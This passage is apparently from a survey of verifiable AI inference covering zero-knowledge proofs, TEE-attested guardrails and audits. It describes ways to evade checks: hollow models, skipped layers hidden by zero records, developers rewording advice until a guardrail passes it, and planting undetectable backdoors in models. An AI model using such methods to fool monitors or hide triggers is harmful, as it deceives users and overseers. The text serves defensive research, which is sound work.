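*Proof of Sampling* (Zhang and Wang, 2024) develops this idea for networks where anyone can run a model. After one computer returns a result, the protocol sometimes picks others at random to repeat the job, and the first computer can't predict which ones. If the results differ, the network decides who cheated. The paper's formula also accounts for collusion. If the cheater controls 10% of the network and there is one checker, about one check in ten is useless, which raises the $0.99 stake to roughly $1.10.

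The analysis assumes that all the computers use the same model and seed, and that honest results match exactly. It also assumes that two dishonest results never match unless the operators colluded. This second assumption seems too optimistic, because two lazy operators could independently download the same popular 4-bit version of the model. With the same seed and repeatable arithmetic, they would return the same wrong text and both get paid.

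### Narrowing a dispute to one step

When two parties disagree about a result, the referee may be a smart contract or a client with a laptop, neither of which could run the whole model. But if two runs start from the same input and end differently, they must first diverge at some step, and the referee only has to check that step.

The referee can find it by bisection. Suppose the calculation has 1,024 steps and each party has saved a hash of its results after every step. The referee first compares the hashes for step 512. If they match, the first difference comes later, and if not, it is at step 512 or earlier. Each comparison halves the range, so ten comparisons leave a single step. Splitting the range into more parts makes the search faster. In a forum discussion of *ERC-8004*, a proposed standard for agent registries, the developer of a service called AgentChain describes splitting it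 into eight, which takes 11 rounds for 4 billion steps.

Arun and colleagues' system, Verde, applies this approach to neural networks. The client gives the same job to at least two providers. If their answers differ, each sends hashes of the inputs and outputs of every operation in the model, such as a matrix multiplication, and the referee finds the first mismatch. The referee can sometimes settle the dispute without recalculating anything, for example when one provider used a weight that isn't in the agreed model. Otherwise it repeats only the disputed operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources the full model needs.

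Verde guarantees the right result if at least one provider is honest. If all are dishonest and give different answers, the referee exposes all but one and accepts the last one's wrong answer. If they all give the same wrong answer, no dispute starts. Using two providers doubles the cost, and with RepOps' 98% overhead, an 8-billion-parameter model would cost about four times as much to run as it would on one provider without RepOps.

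*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) accepts results that differ within set limits, which are three times the largest differences measured for each operation across four types of GPU. A challenger uses these limits to find the first suspicious operation. The system then tests that operation against a looser mathematical limit on rounding errors. If the result passes, a small committee repeats the operation and votes using the measured limits. The team tried to change a model's next token by altering its intermediate values. This never worked within the measured limits, but up to 2.4% of attempts on Qwen3-8B succeeded within the mathematical limit. The system therefore needs an honest majority on the committee to judge results that pass the mathematical test. It added only 0.3% to the response time when nobody disputed the result.

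TAO and *EigenAI* are "optimistic" systems, which accept a result unless someone challenges it within a set time. At least one honest party has to rerun the model during that time, and in TAO that party needs computing power comparable to the provider's. *EigenAI* describes a single honest replica as enough to detect fraud, but punishing fraud requires a committee to rerun the job and vote. The system assumes that honest verifiers hold at least two-thirds of the money staked by all verifiers. An operator loses its stake unless two-thirds of the committee confirm its result, so a dishonest group with more than a third of the votes could make an honest operator lose its stake.

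Volunteers may not be willing to check results. Suppose a rerun costs $0.01 and a successful challenger receives the whole $0.99 stake. Checking pays only if more than about 1% of results are false. If cheating is rarer than that, volunteers lose money and stop checking, which makes cheating safe again. Zhang and Wang describe this as a flaw in most such systems and avoid it by having the protocol order and pay for random checks. *EigenAI* similarly suggests funding small audits from users' fees.

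A successful challenge may still come too late for the buyer. AgentChain normally allows 24 hours for challenges, so a buyer who wants a final answer has to wait a day before merging the code change. A buyer who merges it immediately may later learn that a cheaper model wrote the review. In *EigenAI*, the forfeited stake goes mainly to the challengers and verifiers, while Zhang and Wang's design gives the client a refund and a third of the stake. If the review came with a proof that needed no rerun, the buyer could check the computation before merging.

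## Zero-knowledge proofs that an output came from committed weights

A cryptographic proof of inference would let the buyer of review 17 check the computation without rerunning the model or trusting the provider's hardware. The provider would have to produce the proof, which in the leading systems of 2026 takes roughly 40 to 100 times as long as running the model.

### The formal claim

Gong, Liu and Li (2026), in *Hollow-LLM Attack*, describe the usual set-up. The provider publishes the model's architecture A, which includes the number of layers and their widths, and a commitment to the secret weights W. For each prompt x, it returns an output y and a proof. If the provider samples tokens at random, the seed is public too. A valid proof establishes the following claim, apart from a negligible chance of error:

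There exist weights W that match the commitment, and the architecture A with the weights W turns x into y.

Proving only that matching weights exist is a weak guarantee, because a hash is so much shorter than a model that almost any hash value matches some set of weights, even if nobody could ever find them. Song therefore requires a stronger property called knowledge soundness, under which a provider can pass only if it holds the matching data.

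The claim covers neither the model's name nor how the provider arrived at y.

### From a network to equations

To prove that an output came from committed weights, the provider first has to express the model as equations between whole numbers. If one step multiplies the inputs 2 and 4 by the weights 3 and 5 and adds the results, the equation is 3 × 2 + 5 × 4 = 26. The trace is the full list of numbers in the calculation. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which describes a proof system for open-weight models, puts the trace at about 600 billion numbers when Qwen2.5-32B processes 16,384 tokens.

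Proof systems do their arithmetic modulo a prime p, keeping only the remainder after dividing by p. Sable's prime is 2³¹ − 2²⁴ + 1, or about 2.1 billion, because GPUs handle numbers of that size quickly. But keeping only remainders can hide errors. If p were 17, the product 5 × 4 = 20 would count as 3, and a provider could pass off 3 as the right answer. Sable therefore also proves that the intermediate numbers stay within limits, so that no equation can hold only because a number wrapped around p.

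Checking every equation separately would take the verifier longer than rerunning the model. A method called sumcheck avoids this. It works as follows if a dishonest provider claims that the sum above is 27:

1. The weights 3 and 5 define a straight line, W(t) = 3 + 2t, which equals 3 at t = 0 and 5 at t = 1. The inputs 2 and 4 define A(t) = 2 + 2t.
2. Multiplying the lines gives g(t) = 6 + 10t + 4t². Its values at 0 and 1 are 6 and 20, which add up to the correct answer, 26.
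3. To defend its claim, the provider has to send a formula whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 27, such as 6 + 11t + 4t².
4. The verifier picks a random t, say 10. The provider's formula gives 516, but W(10) × A(10) = 23 × 22 = 506, so the check fails.

Two different formulas of this kind agree for at most two values of t, and Sable chooses t from about 2¹²⁴ possibilities. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of 4,096 products takes 12 rounds. For a matrix product, the verifier first combines the rows and columns using random multipliers, which turns the product into one long sum.

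In step 4, the verifier needs W(10) and A(10) but has neither the weights nor the inputs. The provider supplies W(10) with a short proof that it agrees with the commitment. The inputs came from the previous layer, so the verifier checks A(10) by applying the same method to that layer, and works back through the model to the prompt.

The provider can generate the random number t without the verifier being online, by hashing everything it has sent so far. If the provider changes its formula, the hash and therefore t change too, so it can't fit a false formula to a known t.

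A value like W(10) = 23 reveals something about the weights. It gives one equation with two unknowns, so a second value would be enough to work out both weights. Zero-knowledge systems hide such values with random masks. Sable has no masks, and Solberg calculates that it would leak a closed model's weights after about 20,000 proofs.

### Lookup tables for nonlinear steps

A language model rounds numbers, calculates exponentials and applies nonlinear functions between its matrix products. Sums and products can't directly express these steps, so proof systems handle them with lookup tables that list each allowed input with its output. The provider proves that every input-output pair it used is in the table.

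One common method, LogUp, adds up fractions. Suppose the provider used table entries 2, 2 and 5, where each number stands for an input-output pair. It states how often it used each entry, and the verifier checks this equation at a random X:

1/(X − 2) + 1/(X − 2) + 1/(X − 5) = 2/(X − 2) + 1/(X − 5)

If the provider had used 9, which isn't in the table, the left side would contain 1/(X − 9), and no term on the right side could cancel it.

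This method has a loophole for very large models. The equation uses arithmetic modulo p, so if the provider used the false entry exactly p times, that entry's fractions would add up to zero. This is possible because the trace for 16,384 tokens needs about 700 billion lookups, hundreds of times p. Sable closes the loophole by splitting the lookups into groups of at most 2³⁰, about half of p, and counting each group separately.

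### Why earlier systems proved an integer copy

The equations need exact whole numbers, but providers normally run models in floating-point arithmetic, where the result can depend on the batch and the chip. Systems such as zkLLM and zkGPT therefore proved the computation of a version of the model that used whole numbers and approximated the nonlinear steps. If the provider wrote review 17 with the ordinary model, the whole-number version might produce a different word where two candidates were nearly tied, and an honest provider would then be unable to produce a valid proof. Song adds that such failures leak information, because whether a proof is possible depends on the model's hidden intermediate values.

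A provider can avoid the mismatch by serving the integer model to clients. Solberg found that the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B agreed with the 16-bit model on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions in a standard set of Wikipedia text. Solberg also found that the integer versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. The integer model's review might use different words but would probably be about as good. A buyer would still want to see the integer model's test scores before paying for proofs, because the original's scores don't apply to it directly.

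### The cost of a complete proof

In 2024, zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one inference by the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM took 388.3 seconds for the 7-billion-parameter version, and that the proof was 183 kB and took 2.36 seconds to check. In 2025, zkGPT proved an inference by GPT-2, a small model from 2019, in 21.8 seconds on an ordinary processor.

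Two systems from November 2026 handle much larger jobs. One of them, Sable, proved a 4,096-token run of Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, at an estimated cost of 6.4 cents. Per parameter and token, it was 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced the other system, FlashProve, which the company developed with outside cryptographers. FlashProve works on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with 400.7 billion parameters that uses about 16 billion of them for each token. On one H100 GPU, it proves about 111 tokens per second in a batch of 24 requests, or roughly nine seconds per 1,024-token request.

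| System | Model | Proving time | Proof size | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388 seconds | 183 kB | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | 141 MB | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 1,024 tokens | about 9 seconds, in a batch of 24 | 18.8 MB | Yes |

Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts FlashProve's overhead at 70 to 95 times. Song explains that such figures compare proving time with the time a fast commercial set-up takes to read the same text. A model takes longer to write a code review than to read one, so the overhead relative to writing is probably smaller. Sable's proofs took 41 to 50 times as long as running its integer model. Adding a few cents for a proof is affordable for a code review that costs several dollars, but not for every message in a free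 chatbot.

The two systems also prove different things. Solberg points out that FlashProve's default setting checks only one token, the most likely one to follow the given text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard. It doesn't check random sampling, and a reply that someone has cut short still passes. That would be a serious gap for review 17 if the missing part described a bug. A Sable proof covers every generated token, the random sampling and the rule for when to stop. FlashProve, however, hides the weights, and its developers verified the protocol's mathematics with Lean, a proof-checking program.

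### FlashProve-Next and spot checks

A provider could reduce the work of proving by covering only random parts of the computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a protocol that commits to a model's whole trace in 5.8 milliseconds and then opens the values along one path through the network. But this reveals the weights on that path, and it replaces the usual cryptographic assumptions with assumptions about how well different models' values can be told apart.

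Song's FlashProve-Next combines random checks with zero-knowledge proofs. Despite the name, it is the work of an independent researcher, not of Anthropic. It is meant for closed models running in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, so the provider doesn't have to serve an integer copy. For review 17, it would work as follows:

1. Before selling any reviews, the provider publishes an identifier that commits it to the weights it actually uses, their number format, any hidden system prompt and the rule for sampling tokens. A one-time proof shows that the committed data are well formed.
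2. The buyer sends its code with a fresh nonce.
3. The provider runs the model normally while its software records the numbers that go into and come out of each matrix product and attention step. It puts this trace in a Merkle tree.
4. A hash of the tree's root, the request and the finished review selects random pieces of the computation and random tokens to check.
5. The proof recalculates each selected piece from its recorded inputs and confirms that the recorded output is within a set rounding limit. For each selected token, it confirms that the sampling rule allows that choice.
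6. The buyer checks the proof without learning the weights, the hidden prompt or which pieces the proof covered.

Unlike a hash of the weights, the identifier would change if the provider edited its system prompt, although the prompt would stay secret.

The rounding limits in step 5 work because each recalculation starts from the recorded inputs, so errors can't build up from one piece to the next. When Song tried checking only whole layers, the calculated limits became so wide that almost anything would have passed. In one case the limit was about 10⁸⁸ times the size of the change the layer made.

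Limits on single operations were much tighter. In tests on two small models, all 392,928 honest pieces of computation stayed within them. Song then simulated cheating by reducing Qwen3-0.6B's weights to 4 bits, and every quantized matrix product fell outside its limit. But the limits depend on the software's settings. With a default setting in the PyTorch software library, 2,268 of 3,024 recorded results in two kinds of operation exceeded the limits, some by a factor of 31. An honest provider using that setting would fail its own checks. Switching to more precise settings slowed the model by only 1–3%.

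Song simulated a provider that skipped every other layer, saving 38% of the work, and that recorded zeros as the inputs to the missing operations. The checks flagged only about 0.01% of the computation, because any weight multiplied by zero gives zero and so the false records were arithmetically correct. The revised rule counts a piece of the computation as wrong if any step it depends on fails, which flags nearly all of the computation in the same run.

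### How much of the computation may be wrong

With random checks, the guarantee applies only when the share of errors reaches a threshold, which is 50% by default in FlashProve-Next. A provider has almost no chance of passing if at least half of the computation or half of the tokens are wrong. Smaller shares count as acceptable, so a provider can still pass with just under half of the committed computation wrong.

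The number of checks depends on the threshold and on how often a cheating provider can try again. The provider generates the random selection itself by hashing its own data. If it dislikes the result, it can change a random value in the data and get a new selection. The system therefore needs enough checks, k, to satisfy:

attempts × (1 − threshold)ᵏ ≤ allowed chance of success

Song assumes up to 2⁶⁴ attempts. With a threshold of 50%, 105 checks leave a chance of 2⁶⁴ × 0.5¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻⁴¹, or less than one in a trillion. The system makes 105 checks on the computation for the prompt, 105 on the computation for the generated text and 105 on the choice of tokens, or 315 in all. Stricter thresholds raise the cost:

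| Threshold | Total checks | Approximate proving cost |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 315 | 1× |
| 30% | 615 | 1.95× |
| 20% | 981 | 3.1× |
| 10% | 2,073 | 6.6× |

Every selected piece has to pass, so smaller cheats are risky too. If 10% of the computation for the generated text is wrong, 105 random checks all miss it about once in 64,000 attempts. But a provider that can keep drawing new selections could make 64,000 attempts with little computation. To prevent this, FlashProve-Next has a mode in which the client or an auditor keeps a commitment to the finished reply before supplying the random number that selects the checks. The provider gets only one draw, so Song considers 51 checks of each kind enough.

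Random checks offer little protection against small edits. Suppose review 17 has 600 tokens and a dishonest provider changes "one serious bug" to "no serious bug" by replacing a single token. The 105 token checks would miss it with probability (599/600)¹⁰⁵, or about 84%. Song explicitly leaves small edits out of scope, since they don't save the provider any computing. For a buyer who worries more about a changed verdict than about a cheap model, a proof that covers every token is worth the extra computing.

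### Measured costs and open parts

In the main test of the newest version, Song proved a reply from Qwen3-0.6B in 450.2 seconds of GPU time, using 153 checks and an auditor's random number. The proof was 8 MiB and took 10.76 seconds to verify on an ordinary processor. The paper also reports a verification time of 10.1 milliseconds, but only for a small test circuit of 64 rows, and the fast verifier can't yet handle a complete reply.

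Including preparation, the proof took 569.8 seconds, about 103 times as long as writing the reply. So far, spot checks haven't taken less time relative to running the model than complete proofs by Sable or FlashProve, although the models and hardware differ, and FlashProve-Next has the harder task of hiding the architecture and the prompt as well as the weights. To limit the time spent on proofs, Song proposes committing to every reply but proving at most 1% of them, chosen at random. The buyer of review 17 would then usually receive a commitment without a proof, and would have to rely on the provider's fear of being caught.

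Several parts are unfinished:

- Song has not shown a complete proof for a closed model with 30 billion parameters or more. A test on Qwen3-4B used only six checks, and a test on a 30-billion-parameter model exposed some of the weights and didn't link the computation to the text the client received.
- The newest version has no complete proof that it is zero-knowledge. Part of its protection against cheating also rests on an assumption that Song has not yet proved.
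- It can hide the architecture only among similar models, and some newer kinds of attention have no proven rounding limits.

The system also deliberately leaves some things unchecked. It does not verify the truth of results from outside tools, and it tolerates some shortcuts on long prompts, where a model can ignore many earlier tokens with little effect on the result. In Song's tests with 32,768 tokens, a provider that knew exactly which tokens to ignore could have saved 33–37% of the work while staying within the rounding limits. Blanking out most of the prompt's computation above an early layer might save about 70% of the work on the prompt while the checks count only 4% of the computation as wrong. Song considers this trick too exotic to be worth preventing, but has not measured its effect on answer quality.

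### Hollow models

Even a complete proof with no threshold establishes only that the computation was correct, not how much computation the provider did. Gong and colleagues show how a provider could advertise a large model, run a small one and still produce valid proofs.

Most language models consist of repeated blocks that add something to their input. In simplified form, one part of a block calculates:

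output = x + f(xW₁)W₂

Here x is the list of numbers entering the block, W₁ and W₂ are matrices of weights, and f is a nonlinear function. If every number in W₂ is zero, the added part is zero and the output is x. Setting the attention weights to zero has the same effect on the rest of the block. A provider can therefore take a model with 6 layers, add 6 layers of zeros, commit to the result and advertise a 12-layer model. It runs only the 6 real layers to answer a client, because the others don't change the output.

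The proof is valid because the published architecture with the committed weights produces this output, but clients may wrongly infer that the provider ran a large model. Gong and colleagues found this inference in published descriptions. Ledger, a maker of cryptocurrency wallets, describes such a proof as including the model's size and "confirming that a certain computation has been done".

A provider can also make a model look wider by duplicating each internal vector, so that 512 numbers become 1,024, and arranging the weights so that the copies never mix. The final layer then uses one copy or averages the two. This works with the position encoding in most modern models but fails with an older kind that depends on the model's width in a fixed way.

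Gong and colleagues combined both methods on a small model, using zkGPT's proof procedure. They doubled the model's declared depth to 12 layers and its declared width to 1,024 but kept running the original, and the answers stayed the same. A genuine model of the declared size took 2.4 times as long as the original to read a prompt and 3.1 times as long to generate text. Proving took as much computation for the inflated model as for the genuine large one, nearly five times as much as for the small model.

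How much a hollow model saves the provider therefore depends on how often the provider has to prove its outputs. Suppose, for illustration, that a reply costs 1 cent to generate with the small model and 3 cents with a real large one, and that a proof for the declared size costs 150 cents. If every reply needs a proof, the hollow model costs 151 cents per reply instead of 153, a saving of about 1%. If the provider makes proofs affordable by proving only a random one in 100 replies, the average costs fall to 2.5 and 4.5 cents, and the hollow model saves 44%.

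The academic reviewers who accepted the paper still doubted the motive, since many clients judge a model by its answers, not its number of parameters. If the small model is much worse than its declared size suggests, clients may notice, and if it is nearly as good, the provider may gain little. The buyer of review 17, for instance, wants the bugs found and does not care how large the model is. Gong and colleagues reply that some prices and usage quotas depend on a model's declared size, and that a modest exaggeration could add up to large savings over many requests.

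### Public weights, tests and reference commitments

One countermeasure is to make the provider prove that its weights aren't all zero. This would add considerably to the computation each proof requires, and Gong and colleagues doubt that it would be enough. The copied numbers in a widened model aren't zero, but they don't make the model more capable. A provider could look for other arrangements of weights that pass any given test, and it may be impossible to rule them all out.

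Publishing the weights is more effective, because anyone could then recompute the commitment and see the blocks of zeros or the repeated copies. Gong and colleagues exclude public weights from their attack.

Clients or auditors can test a closed model's performance. Difficult questions may expose a small model that the provider claims is large, but they can't measure its size, because a well-trained small model can outperform a larger one. Proofs make these tests more useful by preventing the provider from using a better model just for the test. If the provider has to prove each answer against one commitment, the same committed model has to pass the test and produce the later replies. With occasional audits, this holds only if the provider can't predict which replies it will have to prove.

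With a reference commitment, an independent evaluator tests a closed model, requires proofs of its answers and publishes the commitment with the scores. The buyer of a later review can then check the review's proof against that commitment. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report on FAR.AI's website, describes this kind of version check as commercially useful and feasible with current methods. A hollow model could still obtain a reference commitment, but its published scores would be those of the small model inside it, so the buyer would know how well it had performed even if its declared size was false.

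The evaluator's commitment must also cover everything that affected the scores, including any hidden prompt and the sampling rule, as FlashProve-Next's identifier does. If the provider changed either after the test, the buyer would see a new identifier and know the old scores might no longer apply.

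## Proof that a guardrail ran, and why it does not prove a safe or true answer

A buyer can use a test score to see how a model did in the past, but not whether anything will stop it from giving a harmful answer today. Many agents therefore run a guardrail, a program that screens their inputs, actions or outputs. If the agent runs on the developer's server, its users can't see whether the guardrail is switched on. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes how a developer could prove that it is.

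### A public guardrail around a private agent

Developers rarely want to publish a whole agent, because its system prompt and other details are trade secrets. Jin and colleagues therefore divide the software into a public wrapper, which contains the guardrail, and a private agent that runs inside it:

1. The developer starts the wrapper in a Nitro enclave, Amazon's version of a TEE. Amazon's system measures the wrapper, including the guardrail and its settings.
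2. The developer loads the private agent. It arrives after the measurement, so the quote reveals nothing about it.
3. A user sends a request. The agent can reach a language model only through a relay in the wrapper, which applies the guardrail to every input, tool call and output.
4. Amazon's system signs a quote that covers the measurement, the request and the response. The user checks it against the public code and the two messages.

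If everything matches, the user knows that the response r equals f(x, s), where f is the wrapper with its guardrail, x is the request and s is the agent, which is kept secret.

The team built this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, with GPT-5.1 as its model. They ran it as a bot on the messaging service Telegram. In a sample chat, a user with $20,000 in savings asks whether to put all of it into a newly launched crypto token. The bot advises against it and offers the evidence that its answer passed through the wrapper.

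To test the checks, the team changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the quote in 100 and the response in another 100. Verification correctly failed every time. The trials did not include attacks on the hardware or on Amazon's signing keys, so they don't show whether verification would catch the forgeries described earlier.

The enclave made each step between 25% and 38% slower, mainly because of extra encryption and network relays:

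| Step | In the enclave | Outside it | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety check with Llama Guard 3 | 0.55 s | 0.42 s | 30% |
| Writing the response, same test | 2.83 s | 2.05 s | 38% |
| Fact check with Loki | 20.4 s | 16.0 s | 28% |
| Writing the response, same test | 2.41 s | 1.93 s | 25% |

Producing a quote took another 98 milliseconds, and checking it took 5. The server cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for one that could run the agent without an enclave, but still only about $140 a month. It cost more mostly because the enclave needs enough memory to hold the whole system, including its own operating-system kernel.

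The prototype proves less than the design could. Llama Guard 3 and GPT-5.1 both ran on outside services, so the quote covers the code that called them but not their weights. The wrapper can check that it has reached the genuine service, but the user still has to trust that service to run the right model. In the Telegram version, the quote also leaves out the request, so a dishonest developer could take a signed "yes" to a harmless question and present it as the answer to a dangerous one.

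### What the guardrails missed

Llama Guard 3 is a language model from Meta that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. On ToxicChat, a set of real conversations between users and a chatbot, it recognised 54% of the unsafe items. At that rate, about 46% of unsafe items would pass, each with a valid proof that the guardrail had run.

The guardrail also flagged 11% of the safe items. Suppose a service handles 10,000 items, of which 100 are unsafe. At the same error rates, the guardrail would catch 54 of the unsafe items, miss 46 and block 1,089 safe ones, so about 95% of its alarms would be false. The developer would be tempted to make the guardrail less strict, which would let more unsafe items through.

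Loki, an open-source fact checker, extracts claims from a response and searches the web for evidence. On a set of knowledge questions, it caught 81% of the false items but accepted only 61% of the true ones. The other 19% of false items would pass with a valid proof that the check ran, and about a quarter of everything Loki accepted was false. Jin and colleagues warn against advertising their system as "proof of safety".

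A guardrail can do much better if its rules are exact. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) describes a test environment that lets regulators check an agent's behaviour without seeing its weights. A planner model turns the user's request into a list of expected tool calls before the agent reads any outside data. A monitor in a TEE then hashes each call the agent proposes and compares the result with the next hash on the list. In tests with three models, these comparisons blocked every unauthorised call and allowed every permitted one.

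Privacy law was harder to enforce, because comparing hashes can't show whether a disclosure is legal. The system uses a language model to decide this. The model blocked all the illegal disclosures by two of the agents but only 81.8% of those by the third, and it allowed between 90% and 96% of the legal ones. Duddu and colleagues describe the model's accuracy as "empirically evaluated and not proven".

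Even the exact checks depend on the list, so if the planner wrongly lists emailing a file to a stranger as an expected action, the email matches and goes out. The monitor also can't detect what a tool does internally. By itself, it stopped 74% of the forbidden system calls (requests to the operating system) in 100 test cases, and stopping the rest required filters in the operating system. The hardware's quote doesn't directly show that those filters were in place, because the software creates them for each request after the hardware has measured the system.

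### The same computation with a different truth

Better guardrails reduce the number of errors, but no guardrail makes it possible to confirm that an answer is true by checking the computation alone. Suppose an agent with a stored list of security flaws tells a user at 9:00 that a software library has no known flaws. At 10:00 somebody publishes one. At 11:00 a second user asks the same question, and the agent gives the same answer because its list is out of date. The program, request, secret data and response are the same both times, and both quotes are valid. Checking the computation can't distinguish the true first answer from the false second one, because only the world outside the computation has changed.

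Safety can also depend on the circumstances. A script that deletes old files may be harmless on a test machine but disastrous if run on a server holding the only copy of a hospital's records.

To conclude from r = f(x, s) that r is safe, a user must also assume that f gives a safe response to every request, with every secret agent, in the situation where someone will use it. The quote provides no evidence for that assumption, and a guardrail recall of 0.54 is evidence against it.

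In *Laminator*, which describes a system for attesting facts about machine-learning models, Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024) say that attestation "guarantees the computations done, not their correctness". Their example is differential privacy, a training technique that limits what a model can reveal about any one person in its data. Attestation can confirm that a developer used the technique, but the code may contain a mistake that breaks the privacy guarantee. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly distinguishes attestation from assurance, which includes evaluations, audits and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail).

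### Developers who practise against the guardrail

The guardrail has to be public so that users can compute its expected measurement. This also lets a dishonest developer run a private copy and practise against it. Suppose the developer wants the agent to recommend a worthless token, and each wording of the advice has a 46% chance of passing. The chance that at least one of five wordings passes is:

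1 − 0.54⁵ ≈ 95%

The five results would not be independent, since a guardrail that catches one wording is more likely to catch a similar one. But the developer can learn from each failure and try as often as it likes. It then writes the successful wording into the secret agent, and users receive the bad advice with a genuine quote. Jin and colleagues give a similar example of a financial news agent that jailbreaks its guardrail by using carefully chosen text to get around it.

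Hiding the guardrail would make such practice harder, but users would then need a trusted auditor to tell them what the measurement represents, and the system is meant to avoid the need for one.

If the private agent can run commands inside the enclave, it might also attack the wrapper and switch off the guardrail after Amazon's system has measured it. Jin and colleagues suggest accepting only agents that consist of prompts, with no executable code, though this would not stop a jailbreak, which needs only text. They also advise users to insist on guardrails that researchers have tested and consider best practice, since few users can judge a guardrail from its code.

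### False data from outside sources

Even if the developer is honest and the guardrail is good, a bad data source can lead to a wrong result. Loki relies on web searches, so someone who plants false pages could get a false claim accepted. The wrapper can verify which website sent a page, but not whether the page is accurate.

A stricter approach is to require signed statements of fact from named sources. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent trying to release new software. Outside sources must first sign statements that three conditions hold. A central program checks each signature, confirms that the statement refers to this particular release, and rejects any statement that has expired. It applies the company's release rules only after these checks.

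These checks prevent the agent from inventing a statement or reusing an old one, but a source can still be wrong. Suppose a testing service signs "all tests passed" because a faulty script skipped every test. The signature is genuine, and the statement is recent and refers to the right release, so the software goes out. The signature does show which service made the mistake. Asking several services would help if they ran separate tests, but not if they all used the same script.

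### Hidden behaviour in the right weights

The model itself may contain a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that only a secret kind of input triggers. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires an outside company to train a model to approve or reject loans. The model does well in the bank's tests, but the company has kept a secret key. The key lets the company change a few minor details of any application, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves it. The company can then sell this service to applicants.

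The company trains a model h and keeps a key k. With k, it can slightly change any input x to get an input x′ for which h gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish h from an honestly trained model.

One construction adds a backdoor to a model by building in a digital signature check. The key's owner hides a valid signature in the small details of an application, and the model reverses its decision when the check passes. Nobody without the key can forge the signature, so a tester who can only send inputs and read the answers has practically no chance of triggering the backdoor. This works for any classifier, a model that chooses between fixed labels. Someone who can inspect the weights might still notice the signature check.

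In a second construction, the company plants a backdoor by choosing the supposedly random numbers that training starts from, while still using the agreed data and training method. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no efficient test can detect this backdoor, even with the weights and the training data, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. The proof covers only two simple kinds of model, so it doesn't show that someone could hide such a backdoor in a large language model.

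Attestation would not reveal either backdoor. The hash would match the weights the company delivered, and a zero-knowledge proof would correctly show that the loan approval came from those weights. Attesting the training would help only if the attestation also covered the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could supply these numbers, or that several servers, at least one of them honest, could generate them together.

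*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a result that favours the defender when attackers can influence a model only through the labels of its training examples. If those examples teach the model to recognise a secret trigger, a defender with equally many labelled examples can repeat the training and learn to recognise it too, so the attacker can't install a trigger that is too hard for the defender to learn. Tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with this. But the defender needs the weights and a good sample of triggers, and a client of a closed model usually has neither. The result also doesn't apply to an attacker who controls the random numbers or edits the weights directly.

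*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that one can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. In a simple case, the correct answers follow a linear rule, so that f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for any r. A user who wants f(x) can choose a random r, ask the model for f(x + r) and f(r), and subtract. The model never receives x, so a trigger hidden in x has no effect. The method requires the correct answers to have a suitable mathematical structure, and there is no obvious equivalent for code reviews.

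### Correct answers put to harmful use

Suppose review 17 correctly reports a bug that would let an attacker read customers' passwords. The buyer can use the report to fix the bug, but a thief who obtains it can use it to steal the passwords. The attestation would be the same in both cases because it doesn't cover what happens after the output is produced.

A guardrail that also checks actions can prevent some misuse. In an example from *KNOX*, a hospital's agent sends a patient's lab results to an insurer for payment. If the agent sent the same results to a marketing company, different legal rules would apply. The system therefore checks the sender, the recipient, the patient, the type of data and the purpose. But it can check only what the agent does, so the hospital's monitor won't detect it if the insurer later sells the results.

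### Test scores tied to particular weights

Defenders of attestation can reply that it works for tests as well as answers. Trusted hardware, like the reference commitments described earlier, can link a model's test scores to its later answers, which gives users some evidence that those answers are good.

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) designed a system in which a model's owner and an auditor each load encrypted data into a TEE. The TEE runs the test without showing the weights to the auditor or the questions to the owner. It then attests to the score and to hashes of the model, the test program and the questions, and publishes the result in a log. When a user later sends a request, another TEE checks that it has loaded the audited model. Its attestation links the model, the request, the answer and the score.

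The prototype ran a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary processors, because Nitro enclaves can't use GPUs. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 cost on an ordinary GPU, and was about 110 times slower. The paper's summary gives a cost ratio of 21.7, but that matches ordinary processors without the enclave.

Attestation adds little running time on protected GPUs. In *PAL*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) ran the MMLU test of general knowledge on three models, using an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100. Attesting the score added 0.9–2.5% to the running time when the questions fitted in protected memory, and 8–11% when the software had to read and hash each question from an unprotected disk. These figures don't include the slowdown from running in a TEE.

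Attested scores could also make proofs of guardrails more useful. If the wrapper's quote identified the guardrail's weights, and an attested test showed that those weights had a recall of 0.54, users would know that the guardrail missed almost half of the unsafe items in that test. Jin and colleagues say that attesting the guardrail instead of the whole agent lets a developer change the agent without repeating a full audit.

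### What an attested score leaves open

In Chantasantitam and colleagues' definition, an attested score establishes the following:

score = Eval(model, tokenizer, test set)

The tokenizer splits text into tokens. The equation guarantees that nobody invented the score, but a buyer has other questions to consider before relying on it.

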